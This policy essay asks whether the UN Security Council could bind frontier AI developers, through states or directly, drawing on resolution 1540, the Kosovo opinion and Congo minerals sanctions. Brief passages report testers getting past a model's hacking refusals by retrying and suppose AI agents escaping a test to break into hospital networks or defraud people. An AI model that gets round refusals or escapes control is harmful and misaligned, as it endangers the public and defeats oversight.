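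States would report on their laws to a committee of the fifteen Council members. Developers would not deal with the committee directly, though they might have to give their governments information for the reports. NYU CIC concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a new subsidiary body on AI. The Council could give the work to the 1540 Committee instead, but that committee has had trouble agreeing on its own programme.

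Another possibility is an international body that certifies national regulators. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the common proposals for AI, citing Trager et al. (2023) and Ho et al. (2023). Baker describes a similar approach, in which international rules would be used to assess a state's oversight rather than individual models or training runs. Certification would give a clearer verdict than the 1540 Committee's matrix, which records what a state has done but doesn't give it a pass or fail. The difficulty is that the United States and China would have to accept a body that could refuse to certify their regulators.

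### Who has proposed binding duties

Most of the published proposals rely on treaties. Baker's paper lists three things that legally binding ("hard") controls could cover: harmful uses of AI, the development of advanced systems, and the supply of computing power. Its suggestions for development include securing model weights, testing systems before release and warning about incidents, which overlap with much of the illustrative resolution. Baker thinks a small group of states could agree sooner than the whole world, but would lack legitimacy unless others could join. In 2024 Baker did not expect a binding agreement soon, though a serious accident or a sudden jump in capabilities could change that.

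Belfield would start with national regulation and then create an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to harmonise and monitor it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also proposes a treaty. It argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from some AI risks unless they cooperate with others. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a draft text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

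A few proposals involve the Council. *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that states make unilateral declarations about military AI and that a Council resolution could then endorse them. This would restrain governments rather than companies. Punzi would widen resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and add guidelines to help states apply the new provisions.

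Nicolini comes closest to proposing an equivalent of resolution 1540 for AI, and offers two options. The Council could amend resolution 1540, which would build on duties that states already understand but would probably meet resistance from technologically advanced countries. Or it could adopt a new resolution on emerging technologies that would require states to control access to cloud-based training resources and create international oversight of private AI development. Nicolini warns that a new resolution could take years to negotiate. The proposal is mainly about AI-enabled weapons, and it lists what a resolution should contain without drafting the clauses. For example, it does not specify how powerful a model must be before the rules apply.

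### The missing treaty

The Council could leave the weapons covered by resolution 1540 undefined in 2004 because treaties had already settled most of the definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and an international organisation inspects its members. No treaty defines a forbidden AI model. Critics can therefore argue that resolution 1540 extended rules most states had already accepted, whereas an AI resolution would require the Council to invent them.

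This is a serious objection, but it exaggerates how precise the older treaties are. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing banned germs, so the same culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention also has no formal inspection system, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. The Council still included biological weapons in resolution 1540.

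Most of the illustrative clauses do not depend on banning any model, either. Paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 applies to pumps and reactor vessels that companies may lawfully sell, and controls on AI could likewise apply to lawful models. The Council would need to specify which models require security, tests and reports, and a computing threshold is one crude but workable way to do so.

The Council has acted without an agreed definition before. In September 2001 it ordered states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, although governments had never agreed on what terrorism was. But some governments then defined terrorism broadly enough to cover peaceful opponents. An equally vague AI resolution could let a government present political censorship of chatbots as a safety measure that the Council had required.

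The objection is weakest against the clause on weapons work, because existing treaties already prohibit such work. It is strongest against compulsory testing for loss of control, where a rule based on peaceful purpose does not help because the developer intends no harm, and where governments have not agreed on which test results should stop a release. The Council could act first on weapons, security and incident reporting, and postpone any power to block a model until states have agreed on a standard.

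## The case that such a duty would not reach company decisions

People who think power over AI has moved from states to companies worry that a government could pass every law the Council asked for and still have little influence over what a frontier developer did next. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that states still matter, but that their authority "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that ...". The essay reviews Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, and Chesterman's main complaint is that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do without asking who is able and willing to do it. Chesterman is discussing global governance in general, not a Chapter VII resolution, but he doubts that governments have firm control over the companies in their territory, which the method of resolution 1540 requires.

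### Decisions inside the firm

According to Chesterman, private firms largely decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A small number of companies in a few countries also control the computing power and cloud services that everyone else needs.

AI developers make their own decisions, but this proves little on its own, because companies in every regulated industry do the same. A pump maker chooses which pumps to design and whom to sell them to, but it must still comply with its export licence. AI would be different only if governments were unable or unwilling to penalise a developer's choices.

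There is good reason to doubt that states want to bind their AI companies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove barriers to these companies because AI adds to national power, and that several official policies in both the United States and China put innovation ahead of governance. Chesterman similarly argued in *Silicon Sovereigns* that governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving developers abroad.

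This could be an argument for a Council resolution. If Washington holds back from regulating because Beijing does, and vice versa, a duty that binds both at once removes part of the reason. The duty would only work if each believed the other was enforcing the rules.

Most other governments would have hardly any frontier training to regulate. According to Center for a New American Security figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and account for all fifty of the top-ranked models. Almost all other countries use the best models through foreign companies' interfaces and cloud services, and depend on those companies' commercial decisions. Laws in these countries would mainly stop a developer from moving there to escape stricter rules.

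### What regulators know

Governments also rely on developers for expertise. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators in complex technical fields find it hard not to defer to the firms they oversee. Both US parties have often supported export controls on AI chips, yet Ball found that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them, was short of funds and working with outdated computer systems. Chesterman writes that when governments have tried to use antitrust and intellectual property law against technology companies, the companies' lawyers have "hopelessly outgunned" the governments' lawyers.

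But governments can hire people who understand the technology. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able experts despite the obstacles of public-sector hiring. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023.

Access is a separate problem because the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and controls the interface through which outsiders use it. Government testers therefore need the developer's cooperation, which in the United States is currently voluntary. A statute could make access compulsory, so this part of the argument depends on current law.

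### Files and fissile material

An inventory check can reveal the theft of nuclear material more easily than the theft of a model's weights. If the records show ten kilograms of plutonium and an inspector weighs only nine, some is missing. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the developer's inventory still looks complete. Paragraph 3(a) of resolution 1540, which requires states to account for sensitive items, is therefore difficult to apply to model weights.

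Chesterman argues more broadly that nuclear energy relies on a well-defined set of techniques and on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, whereas "AI" is a loose term for something with many uses. Atomic bombs are also expensive to build and hard to hide, but AI weapons may not be.

The objection holds for existing models but is much weaker for models that a company has yet to train, because a state can inspect the large data centres that training needs. The state can also require the developer to log who accesses a model's weights, even though it cannot measure them as it would a physical material.

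Controls on training also lose their effect over time. Ball put algorithmic efficiency gains at around 400 percent a year in 2025, on top of cheaper hardware, and expected any expensive capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year. A duty to control the largest developers could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not prevent it.

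### Models that anyone can download

Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. After that, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

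The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, and on simulated computer networks, including one that required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it matched closed models released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders.

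Other estimates of the lag vary, but all are under a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking. It found an average lag of four months across capabilities in general since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they haven't seen.

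A licensing system that covered only closed models might therefore provide four to ten months before a similar ability was free to download. That delay could still be useful, because defenders could fix their software in the meantime. American policy already has this gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article also includes evidence in favor of open models, since Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

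Developers of open-weight models are still subject to law. The state where a company is located can forbid it to publish its weights. Whether a duty reached these models would depend on whether it applied before publication and whether China let such a clause pass.

### Law and the pace of releases

New rules usually take longer to write than new models take to appear. Chesterman describes the regulator's problem using a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Control is easy early in a technology's life, when nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, but it has become expensive and difficult by the time the harms are clear.

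Ball argues that computing thresholds have already fallen behind AI development once. Developers found that they could greatly improve an existing model by training it further in reasoning. Many thresholds would not have covered the resulting models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Developers also adjust their models' weights almost every week, so it is not obvious when one model ends and another begins.

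Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The rules would cover every model a frontier developer trained, including those for internal use, as well as its security and research practices. The Council could write a resolution in the same way, specifying the type of company and leaving states to update the technical details. This would solve much of the problem with thresholds, though it would not speed up legislatures.

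Chesterman also thinks that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, just as it took the Second World War to create the UN. In 2025 Chesterman saw no evidence that AI had caused harm as visceral as the bombing of Hiroshima. By mid-2026, Chesterman noted, worries about cybersecurity were starting to change governments' calculations.

### "Call on" companies

When UN members do agree on a text about technology, they tend to use firmer language for states than for companies. Chesterman's example is the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a summit in September 2024. In it, states commit to ensuring by 2030 that their laws on digital technology comply with international law, including human rights law, but they only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights and principles. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, similarly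 "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", even though companies already have to obey domestic laws.

Chesterman takes this as a sign that norms adopted by states are hard to apply to private companies. Chesterman adds that UN bodies are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies and often strongly oppose it.

The Compact, however, is weak evidence against an indirect obligation. It does not bind states either, so it cannot show what happens when the Council orders them to act. Resolution 1540 did not need to address exporters directly, because it ordered governments to regulate them. The Compact is better evidence of what governments have been willing to sign. It did not even mention an international AI agency, despite the Secretary-General's early enthusiasm for one.

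### Licensed private regulators

Some people who doubt that governments can keep up with AI would have private bodies do much of the regulating. Ball's plan is the most detailed. A legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them, or none. The chosen regulator would audit the developer once a year and certify it if it met the standards.

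In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people.

Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's plan, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But the penalty is blunt, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a regulator whose clients included most of the industry.

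Ball saw no path to global governance of AI in 2025 and thought the United States should focus on domestic rules that other countries could copy. Ball argues that private regulators work across borders more easily than governments do.

American lawmakers have since taken up parts of the idea. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), California's SB 813 originally offered certified companies some protection from liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary framework for independent assessors and does not list liability protection among its features. If the final law offers no such protection, developers have much less reason to join than Ball intended.

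A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor it, and Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, supports it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says the bill would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models and let an attorney general ask a court to block a release that a verifier considered too dangerous.

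The further these schemes go, the more they rely on the state. Even Ball's voluntary version needs a legislature to grant the protection and a commission to police the regulators. His version is also compatible with a Council resolution. If the Council required "appropriate" controls on frontier developers, a government could plausibly comply by licensing private verifiers, as long as developers had to use them.

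### Chips, courts and customers

The best reply to Chesterman is that frontier developers need things that only states can provide or permit. Advanced chips are the clearest example. Ball is unenthusiastic about controlling AI through hardware but accepts that frontier AI requires frontier computing power. The most advanced chips are among the hardest products in the world to make, and Chesterman agrees that US export controls have shown that Washington can limit access to them.

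The evidence on how long this will last is still coming in. Ball judged in 2025 that the controls had worked reasonably well, but smugglers were evading them and China was investing heavily in its own chips. Developers had also begun to train modestly capable models on computers in many different places.

The growth of Chinese chip-making matters less for a Council resolution than for American export controls. Export controls work by denying chips to a rival, and they fail once the rival can make its own. Under a universal duty, each government would inspect the data centres in its own territory, and China could do that regardless of who made the chips. Training spread across many small sites is more worrying, as Belfield also accepted, because there could be no large site to inspect.

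Developers also rely on courts to enforce their contracts with cloud providers and customers and to protect their trade secrets. Ball's own plan assumes that developers fear lawsuits, since protection from lawsuits is its main reward for joining. *Sovereign AI* (2025) states that only governments have the formal authority to enforce rules, and that they can nationalise AI development, regulate it strictly or leave companies a good deal of freedom.

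States decide who may sell to their citizens. The European Union has used that power to place extra duties on the largest online platforms. China went much further between 2020 and 2023. Its campaign broke Alibaba into six entities and cut trillions of dollars from the value of Chinese technology companies. Chesterman, who gives this example, suspects that the United States and the European Union would be unwilling to accept such losses.

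So it is hard to argue that the two main host states cannot control frontier developers, but there is a much stronger argument that they may choose not to. As evidence of how far state power depends on who holds office, Chesterman cites the short-lived US export controls on model weights, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A Chapter VII resolution would make such a reversal a breach of the UN Charter, but the United States could still veto any attempt by the Council to respond.

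## The case for addressing companies directly

If host states can control their frontier developers but may choose not to, the Council could try addressing the developers directly. A demand naming the company would make clear who had to do what, even if the host state had passed no law. The Council has some experience to build on. Since the early 1990s, it has given orders to rebel movements and required states to freeze trading companies' assets.

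### What the Kosovo opinion decided

The main legal authority is the International Court of Justice's July 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence from Serbia. The General Assembly had asked whether the declaration complied with international law. The answer depended partly on resolution 1244 of 1999, a Chapter VII resolution that had placed Kosovo under UN administration. The Court had to decide whether that resolution bound the people who issued the declaration, who were neither a state nor an international organisation.

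In paragraphs 115 to 118 of the opinion, the judges looked mainly at the wording of resolution 1244. The Council had made demands of the Kosovo Liberation Army and other armed Kosovo Albanian groups, but the judges found no sign that it meant to impose duties on anyone else besides the UN and its members. They observed that the Council quite often makes demands of actors other than states, and that it had named the Kosovo Albanian leadership in earlier resolutions, though not in this one. They reasoned that whom a resolution binds must be decided case by case, in light of all the circumstances. They concluded that the resolution did not forbid the declaration.

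On this reasoning, the Council can bind a private party if the text shows that it meant to. But the judges never asked whether the Council has the authority to do so, as Borlini points out in *The Security Council and Non-State Domestic Actors*. Öberg (2011), in *The Legal Effects of United Nations Resolutions in the Kosovo Advisory Opinion*, finds it unclear what the Court relied on besides the wording. The opinion also concerned political leaders and armed groups, and the judges did not discuss companies.

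### From armed groups to companies

Borlini counted 335 demands that the Council addressed to parties to internal conflicts, armed groups, individuals and other private entities under Chapter VII between 1990 and 2019. Many repeated existing duties under human rights law or the laws of war, but some went further. In 2017, for example, the Council demanded that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo stop exploiting natural resources illegally, although no general rule of international law directly forbade private parties to do so. This helps the case for addressing developers, because no general rule forbids a company to train a dangerous model either.

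The Council may have come closest to commanding businesses in resolution 2170 of 2014, when it told the "undertakings and entities" associated with Al-Qaida, along with the group's fighters, to disarm and cease all violence. The Council seems never to have given a binding order to a lawful company by name.

Scholars disagree about whether the Council could address companies directly. Borlini sees a good legal basis in Article 40 of the Charter, which lets the Council call on "the parties concerned" to accept provisional measures, such as a ceasefire. Borlini is more doubtful about permanent demands, which would have to rest on Article 41. Governments have tolerated such orders to terrorists, but that does not prove that the Charter gives the Council a general power over private persons.

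Matos (2026), in *The Imposition of International Obligations on Domestic Non-State Actors*, makes a bolder argument, which starts from the fact that war criminals never consented to the law that convicts them. Consent therefore cannot be what makes international law binding on private persons, and Matos infers that states have the capacity to impose duties on them. Because the Council acts on UN members' behalf under Article 24, it can impose these duties for them, on corporations as well as individuals, provided that it addresses the private party specifically. The reliance on Article 24 is probably the weakest step, since governments that gave the Council responsibility for keeping the peace did not obviously authorize it to impose duties on their companies.

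In *The Functional Threshold*, Polackova Van der Ploeg (2020) tries to explain why international law binds some private bodies and not others. On this account, states impose direct duties on a body when they see it as indispensable to the purpose of a set of rules, either because it could defeat that purpose or because its help is needed to achieve it. Corporations can qualify. Treaties make shipowners liable for oil pollution and give mining companies duties on the deep seabed. A frontier developer might also qualify if governments came to believe that international security depended on its conduct. But states could decline to join the treaties that created those duties, whereas a vote of the Security Council's fifteen members can bind every UN member state.

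### Companies on sanctions lists

When the Council deals with a company by name, it normally puts the company on a sanctions list. According to LBMA (2010), the trade association for London's gold market, the Council had by 2010 listed several companies for trading in Congolese minerals on which armed groups had collected payments. Two were gold traders based in Kampala, Machanga and Uganda Commercial Impex.

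A listing names a company but in effect binds it only indirectly. Borlini notes that states remain the only formal addressees of a listing, and that it affects the company only through the measures they take, such as an order to its bank.

Naming a company still makes a government's duty more definite. A government can argue for years about which controls are "appropriate" under resolution 1540, but under an asset freeze the question is simply whether it has frozen Machanga's account.

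### The Congo panel's list of 2002

The Council's largest experiment in naming companies began during the war in the Congo, when it appointed a panel of experts to investigate who was profiting from the country's minerals. The panel's October report (United Nations, 2002) recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies, including diamond traders in Antwerp and three airlines linked to the arms dealer Viktor Bout. It also recommended travel bans and financial restrictions for 54 people.

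A third, more surprising list accused 85 companies, including Barclays, De Beers and Anglo American, of violating a voluntary code of conduct from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dem. Rep. of Congo* (2002). Some of these companies had only indirect ties to the country. A processor in Europe might have bought coltan, an ore used in electronics, without knowing that armed men had forced farmers to dig it.

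The panel wanted to give the 29 companies four to five months to prove that they had stopped, and then to cut them off from banks. In January 2003 the Council instead told the panel to check its findings and talk to the companies. Of the 157 parties on the lists (some names appeared twice), 119 responded, and the panel marked 61 cases as resolved (UN Panel of Experts, *Letter dated 23 October 2003 from the Secretary-General*, 2003).

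The panel called a case "resolved" when it and the company had reached an outcome both could accept, which was not a finding of innocence. These outcomes varied widely. The panel could not compel anyone to hand over documents or testify, and it used a standard of "reasonableness" instead of the proof a court would require. It passed the unresolved cases to the governments with jurisdiction over the companies. In its 2002 report, the panel had already acknowledged that those governments had the power to regulate and punish, and called them complicit if they did nothing.

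Publicity had some effect. Three quarters of the parties answered the panel even though it had no legal power over them, investors began asking about business in the Congo, and some companies reassessed what they were doing there. The evidence for this comes from the panel itself, which had an interest in showing that publicity worked.

### Rules for mineral buyers

The Council's next attempt was closer to ordinary regulation. In 2009 it asked a later group of experts to write guidelines for companies that bought Congolese minerals, as the UN Security Council's *Note by the Chair* recounts. It backed the result in resolution 1952 of November 2010, whose text is in the United Nations' *Renewing Arms Embargo on Democratic Republic of Congo, Security Council Seeks Mandate* (2010). Companies were to exercise "due diligence" in five steps:

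- strengthen their management systems;
- identify and assess the risks in their supply chains;
- design and carry out a response to those risks;
- commission independent audits;
- publish what they had done and found.

The legal wording is much weaker than the list suggests. In paragraph 8, the Council only "calls upon" states to urge companies to follow the steps. Paragraph 9 is a decision, but it concerns the sanctions committee. When the committee considers listing a person or company for supporting armed groups through illicit trade, it should take into account whether they exercised due diligence.

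Borlini reads this as a warning that any business could face sanctions for failing to exercise due diligence, which seems too broad. Under paragraph 9, that failure counts against a company that was supporting an armed group, but it is not a separate ground for listing. Lezhnev (2010), a campaigner, predicted in *U.N. Throws Weight Behind Effort to Curb Conflict Minerals* that the UN would probably sanction companies that ignored the guidelines over the next year. In the following decade the committee added armed groups such as M23 to the Congo list, but apparently no mineral buyer.

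The guidelines became influential mainly because other institutions adopted much the same standard. The UN experts relied on guidance from the OECD (2011), which eleven African heads of state and government endorsed in December 2010. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, required companies that report to the US securities regulator to disclose their use of minerals from the Congo and its neighbours. The Congressional Research Service (2012) found widespread support for using the OECD's standard to apply the law. The legal duty on mineral buyers therefore came from Congress, and it is hard to tell how much the Council's endorsement added.

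The effects in the Congo were mixed. Global Witness, a campaign group, reported in 2011 that the Congolese army had left Bisie, the region's largest tin mine, after more than five years of illegal control. The group saw a chance for companies to buy minerals that did not fund soldiers, but said such chances were local and might not last. In December 2011 the UN experts urged foreign buyers to stay in the region while checking their suppliers, which suggests that some were leaving. The economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in a 2017 study that the American law had increased the looting of civilians and shifted fighting towards gold-mining areas.

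Buyers could protect themselves most cheaply by avoiding the Congo altogether. If the Council told cloud companies to be careful about who trained AI on their computers, they might likewise refuse everyone from countries they considered risky instead of checking each customer.

### Kadi and the right to a hearing

Companies and people on a sanctions list can also challenge the sanctions in court. The Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its Al-Qaida list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to Kadi and to Al Barakaat International Foundation, a Swedish organisation, because neither had been given a fair chance to answer the accusations or to have a court review them.

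The judges reviewed the EU's regulation but not the Council's resolution, so the duty to freeze Kadi's assets remained in international law. The EU then sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept the freeze. He won again in 2010, and the EU lost its final appeal in 2013, after the UN had taken him off the list.

The Council had responded in 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list, but it did not extend the post to its other lists, such as the one for the Congo. A frontier developer would have far better lawyers than a gold trader in Kampala, and some of the evidence against it might be intelligence that governments refused to disclose. If the developer could not see the case against it, it would have a good chance of getting an asset freeze annulled, at least in the EU.

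### What the Council could demand of a frontier developer

A direct demand would probably work best in an emergency. Suppose a developer's AI agents had escaped from a test and were breaking into hospital networks. The Council could demand that the company, by name, shut the agents down, preserve its logs and give investigators access. This demand would fit Article 40 fairly well, since it would be temporary and meant to keep the emergency from getting worse. It would also avoid most of the problems of definition that a general law on AI raises.

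If the company refused, however, the Council would have no agency to send, so in practice the host state's police or regulators would have to enter the building. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states, but some national courts might help. Canada's Supreme Court has held that customary international law can bind corporations, though Matos finds the law in the United States unsettled. Matos also warns that governments may shield private parties from obligations they regard as illegitimate, and that a company's directors may owe conflicting duties to shareholders.

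The Council could threaten to list the developer, but an asset freeze is a poor tool for supervising a lawful business. A gold trader can comply by no longer buying from militias, but a developer with a risky model has to test it, guard it and keep watching how people use it. A full freeze would stop the developer paying the staff who do that work, and its customers would lose a service that many depend on. If the model were open-weight, the freeze would not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

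A narrower measure under Article 41 makes more sense. The Council could require states to stop anyone from supplying advanced chips or cloud computing to the named developer until the developer admits outside testers. Most of the work would fall to the few states where chipmakers and cloud companies are based.

The veto limits all of this, since each of the main host states could use it to protect its own developers. The Council could more easily name a developer that had moved to a smaller country to escape testing rules, so naming would be a useful backup to a general duty on states. That developer could fairly complain that the Council would never treat a company in California the same way.

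Resolution 1952 offers a milder approach. The Council could endorse a due diligence standard for AI developers. If a terrorist group used a company's model, sanctions committees could consult the standard when deciding whether the company was complicit. The five steps would transfer fairly easily, with model risks replacing supply chain risks. A developer that had tested its model and submitted to audits would have a defence. But this would matter only to a company that thought the Council might list it, and the largest developers have little reason to expect that.

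## The case against the Council making rules for AI companies

A government could accept that the Security Council has the power to bind AI companies, directly or through states, and still object to its fifteen members writing the rules. Governments raised this objection to resolution 1540 in 2004, and several of them now add reasons specific to AI.

### Fifteen states legislating for everyone

According to Reaching Critical Will, the Security Council's five permanent members spent months on the draft of resolution 1540 before the ten elected members joined the talks. Most other governments had their chance to speak at an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote. Reaching Critical Will lists 48 that spoke.

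India warned that a Council that both made laws and enforced them under Chapter VII would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. It also refused to accept outside standards on matters that belonged to its own parliament. Indonesia held that states take on legal obligations voluntarily, so all of them should help negotiate the text. Iran argued that the Charter did not make the Council a global legislature, and Nepal urged the Council not to act as parliament, government and court at once. Pakistan, an elected member that year, objected that the five permanent members had both nuclear weapons and the veto, so the Council could never hold them to their own promises to disarm.

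Other governments disliked the method but accepted it in this case. Switzerland thought the Council should legislate only in exceptional circumstances and to meet an urgent need. Algeria, an elected member of the Council, saw such a need because no binding rules dealt with terrorists who sought these weapons.

The sponsors made some changes but kept the resolution under Chapter VII and kept its compulsory controls, which critics had objected to most. At China's request, they dropped an explicit reference to interdicting shipments, and paragraph 10 of the final text calls only for "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law. A footnote limits the definitions to "the purpose of this resolution only", which makes it harder to apply them in other areas of law.

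Some states continued to object after the unanimous vote. At another open debate in February 2007, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role, and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions". Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa also thought that efforts to stop weapons spreading had pushed disarmament aside. States could easily make a similar complaint about AI if the United States and China kept the strongest models while the Council restricted everyone else's. A resolution that applied equally to American and Chinese developers would largely answer that complaint.

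Some of the complaints in 2007 were about paperwork. South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru said small states struggled to produce the reports. An AI resolution could avoid much of this trouble by letting a country with no large data centres say so in a one-page declaration.

### Lawyers on the "world legislature"

In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the legal scholar Stefan Talmon defines a Council decision as legislation if the duties it creates are general and abstract, meaning that they apply to an indefinite number of cases and usually have no end date. Ordinary sanctions don't meet this definition because they deal with one country or conflict, but resolution 1540 does, as does resolution 1373, the 2001 decision on financing terrorism.

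Talmon considered such legislation lawful within limits. Article 39 of the Charter does not require a threat to the peace to be a single crisis, so the Council can treat a general danger such as terrorism as a threat and respond with measures under Article 41, whose list is open-ended. But the duties must be a necessary and proportionate response to the threat, and they need broad support among UN members, who have to carry them out. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would win that support more easily than compulsory testing before release.

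In *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003), Matthew Happold argued that Chapter VII empowers the Council to deal with particular situations, and that the Council had exceeded this power by laying down general rules. Daniel Joyner made a related case against resolution 1540 in *Non-Proliferation Law and the United Nations System* (2007).

The wording of the Charter allows both readings, but later practice favours Talmon's. Most governments that objected in 2004 later reported on how they were carrying out the resolution. The Council legislated again in 2014, when resolution 2178 required all states to criminalise travelling abroad for terrorism. Many governments would now be difficult to persuade that the Council has no power to legislate at all.

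Ian Johnstone argued in *Legislation and Adjudication in the UN Security Council* (2008) that the Council's lawmaking suffers from a "deliberative deficit", meaning too little open argument with the states that must obey. The Council adopted resolution 1373 within weeks of the September 11 attacks with almost no public debate, whereas the sponsors of resolution 1540 at least heard objections and revised the text. On this view, an AI resolution would need longer and wider consultation rather than a different body. The Council could also let the resolution lapse after a few years unless members renewed it, which would weaken the objection that the Council was writing permanent law.

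### The United States, China and Russia

The United States wrote the first draft of resolution 1540, but it is now the most determined opponent of international rules for AI. In September 2025 its delegate told the Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The delegate added that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

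President Donald Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day, Kratsios told the Council that dialogue on AI, there or elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by NYU CIC). He also said that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or to constrain it with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

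The United States objects to global governance in general, not to the Council in particular. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios also accused the General Assembly's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). That month the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the Assembly's scientific panel, which 117 states supported. Moving the talks out of the Council would therefore do little to win over the United States.

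Commercial interest probably plays a part too. The administration wants other countries to adopt American AI along with American standards, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and UN rules would compete with those standards. The veto already protects the United States from any binding Council text, so the word "drift" suggests the administration worries that repeated discussion will create expectations it must later resist.

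China wants global governance of AI, with the UN as its "main channel". Its ambassador, Fu Cong, used that phrase at the Council on 23 September 2026 and again in November, according to Xinhua reports including *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). But Fu did not say that the Council should write the rules. When the General Assembly created its two AI bodies in 2025, Chinese Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called this a significant step forward in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). China has also promoted its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

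Other parts of the Chinese position would make a Council resolution harder to negotiate. Fu defended every country's right to choose its own AI products, encouraged open-source development, and warned against stretching national security to justify technological barriers. China could cite all three against export controls on AI models or a ban on publishing their weights. But in September Fu also called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for firm action against terrorists who misuse AI. China might therefore accept a narrow resolution on terrorism or on reporting incidents.

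Of the three complaints, only Russia's is aimed directly at the Council. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued in September 2026 that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to entrench their lead in AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). He said the Council would barely hear the Global South because Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats. He wanted the subject handled by specialised forums that work by consensus, such as the UN's Global Mechanism on cybersecurity and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Xinhua reports that Russia also wants each state to decide for itself how humans should control AI.

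Repkin has a point about seats, since no African or Latin American country has a permanent one. But "dominate" is too strong. Six of the fifteen members in 2026 are Western (the United States, Britain, France, Denmark, Greece and Latvia), so they need at least three more votes to pass anything, and Russia can block a binding text on its own.

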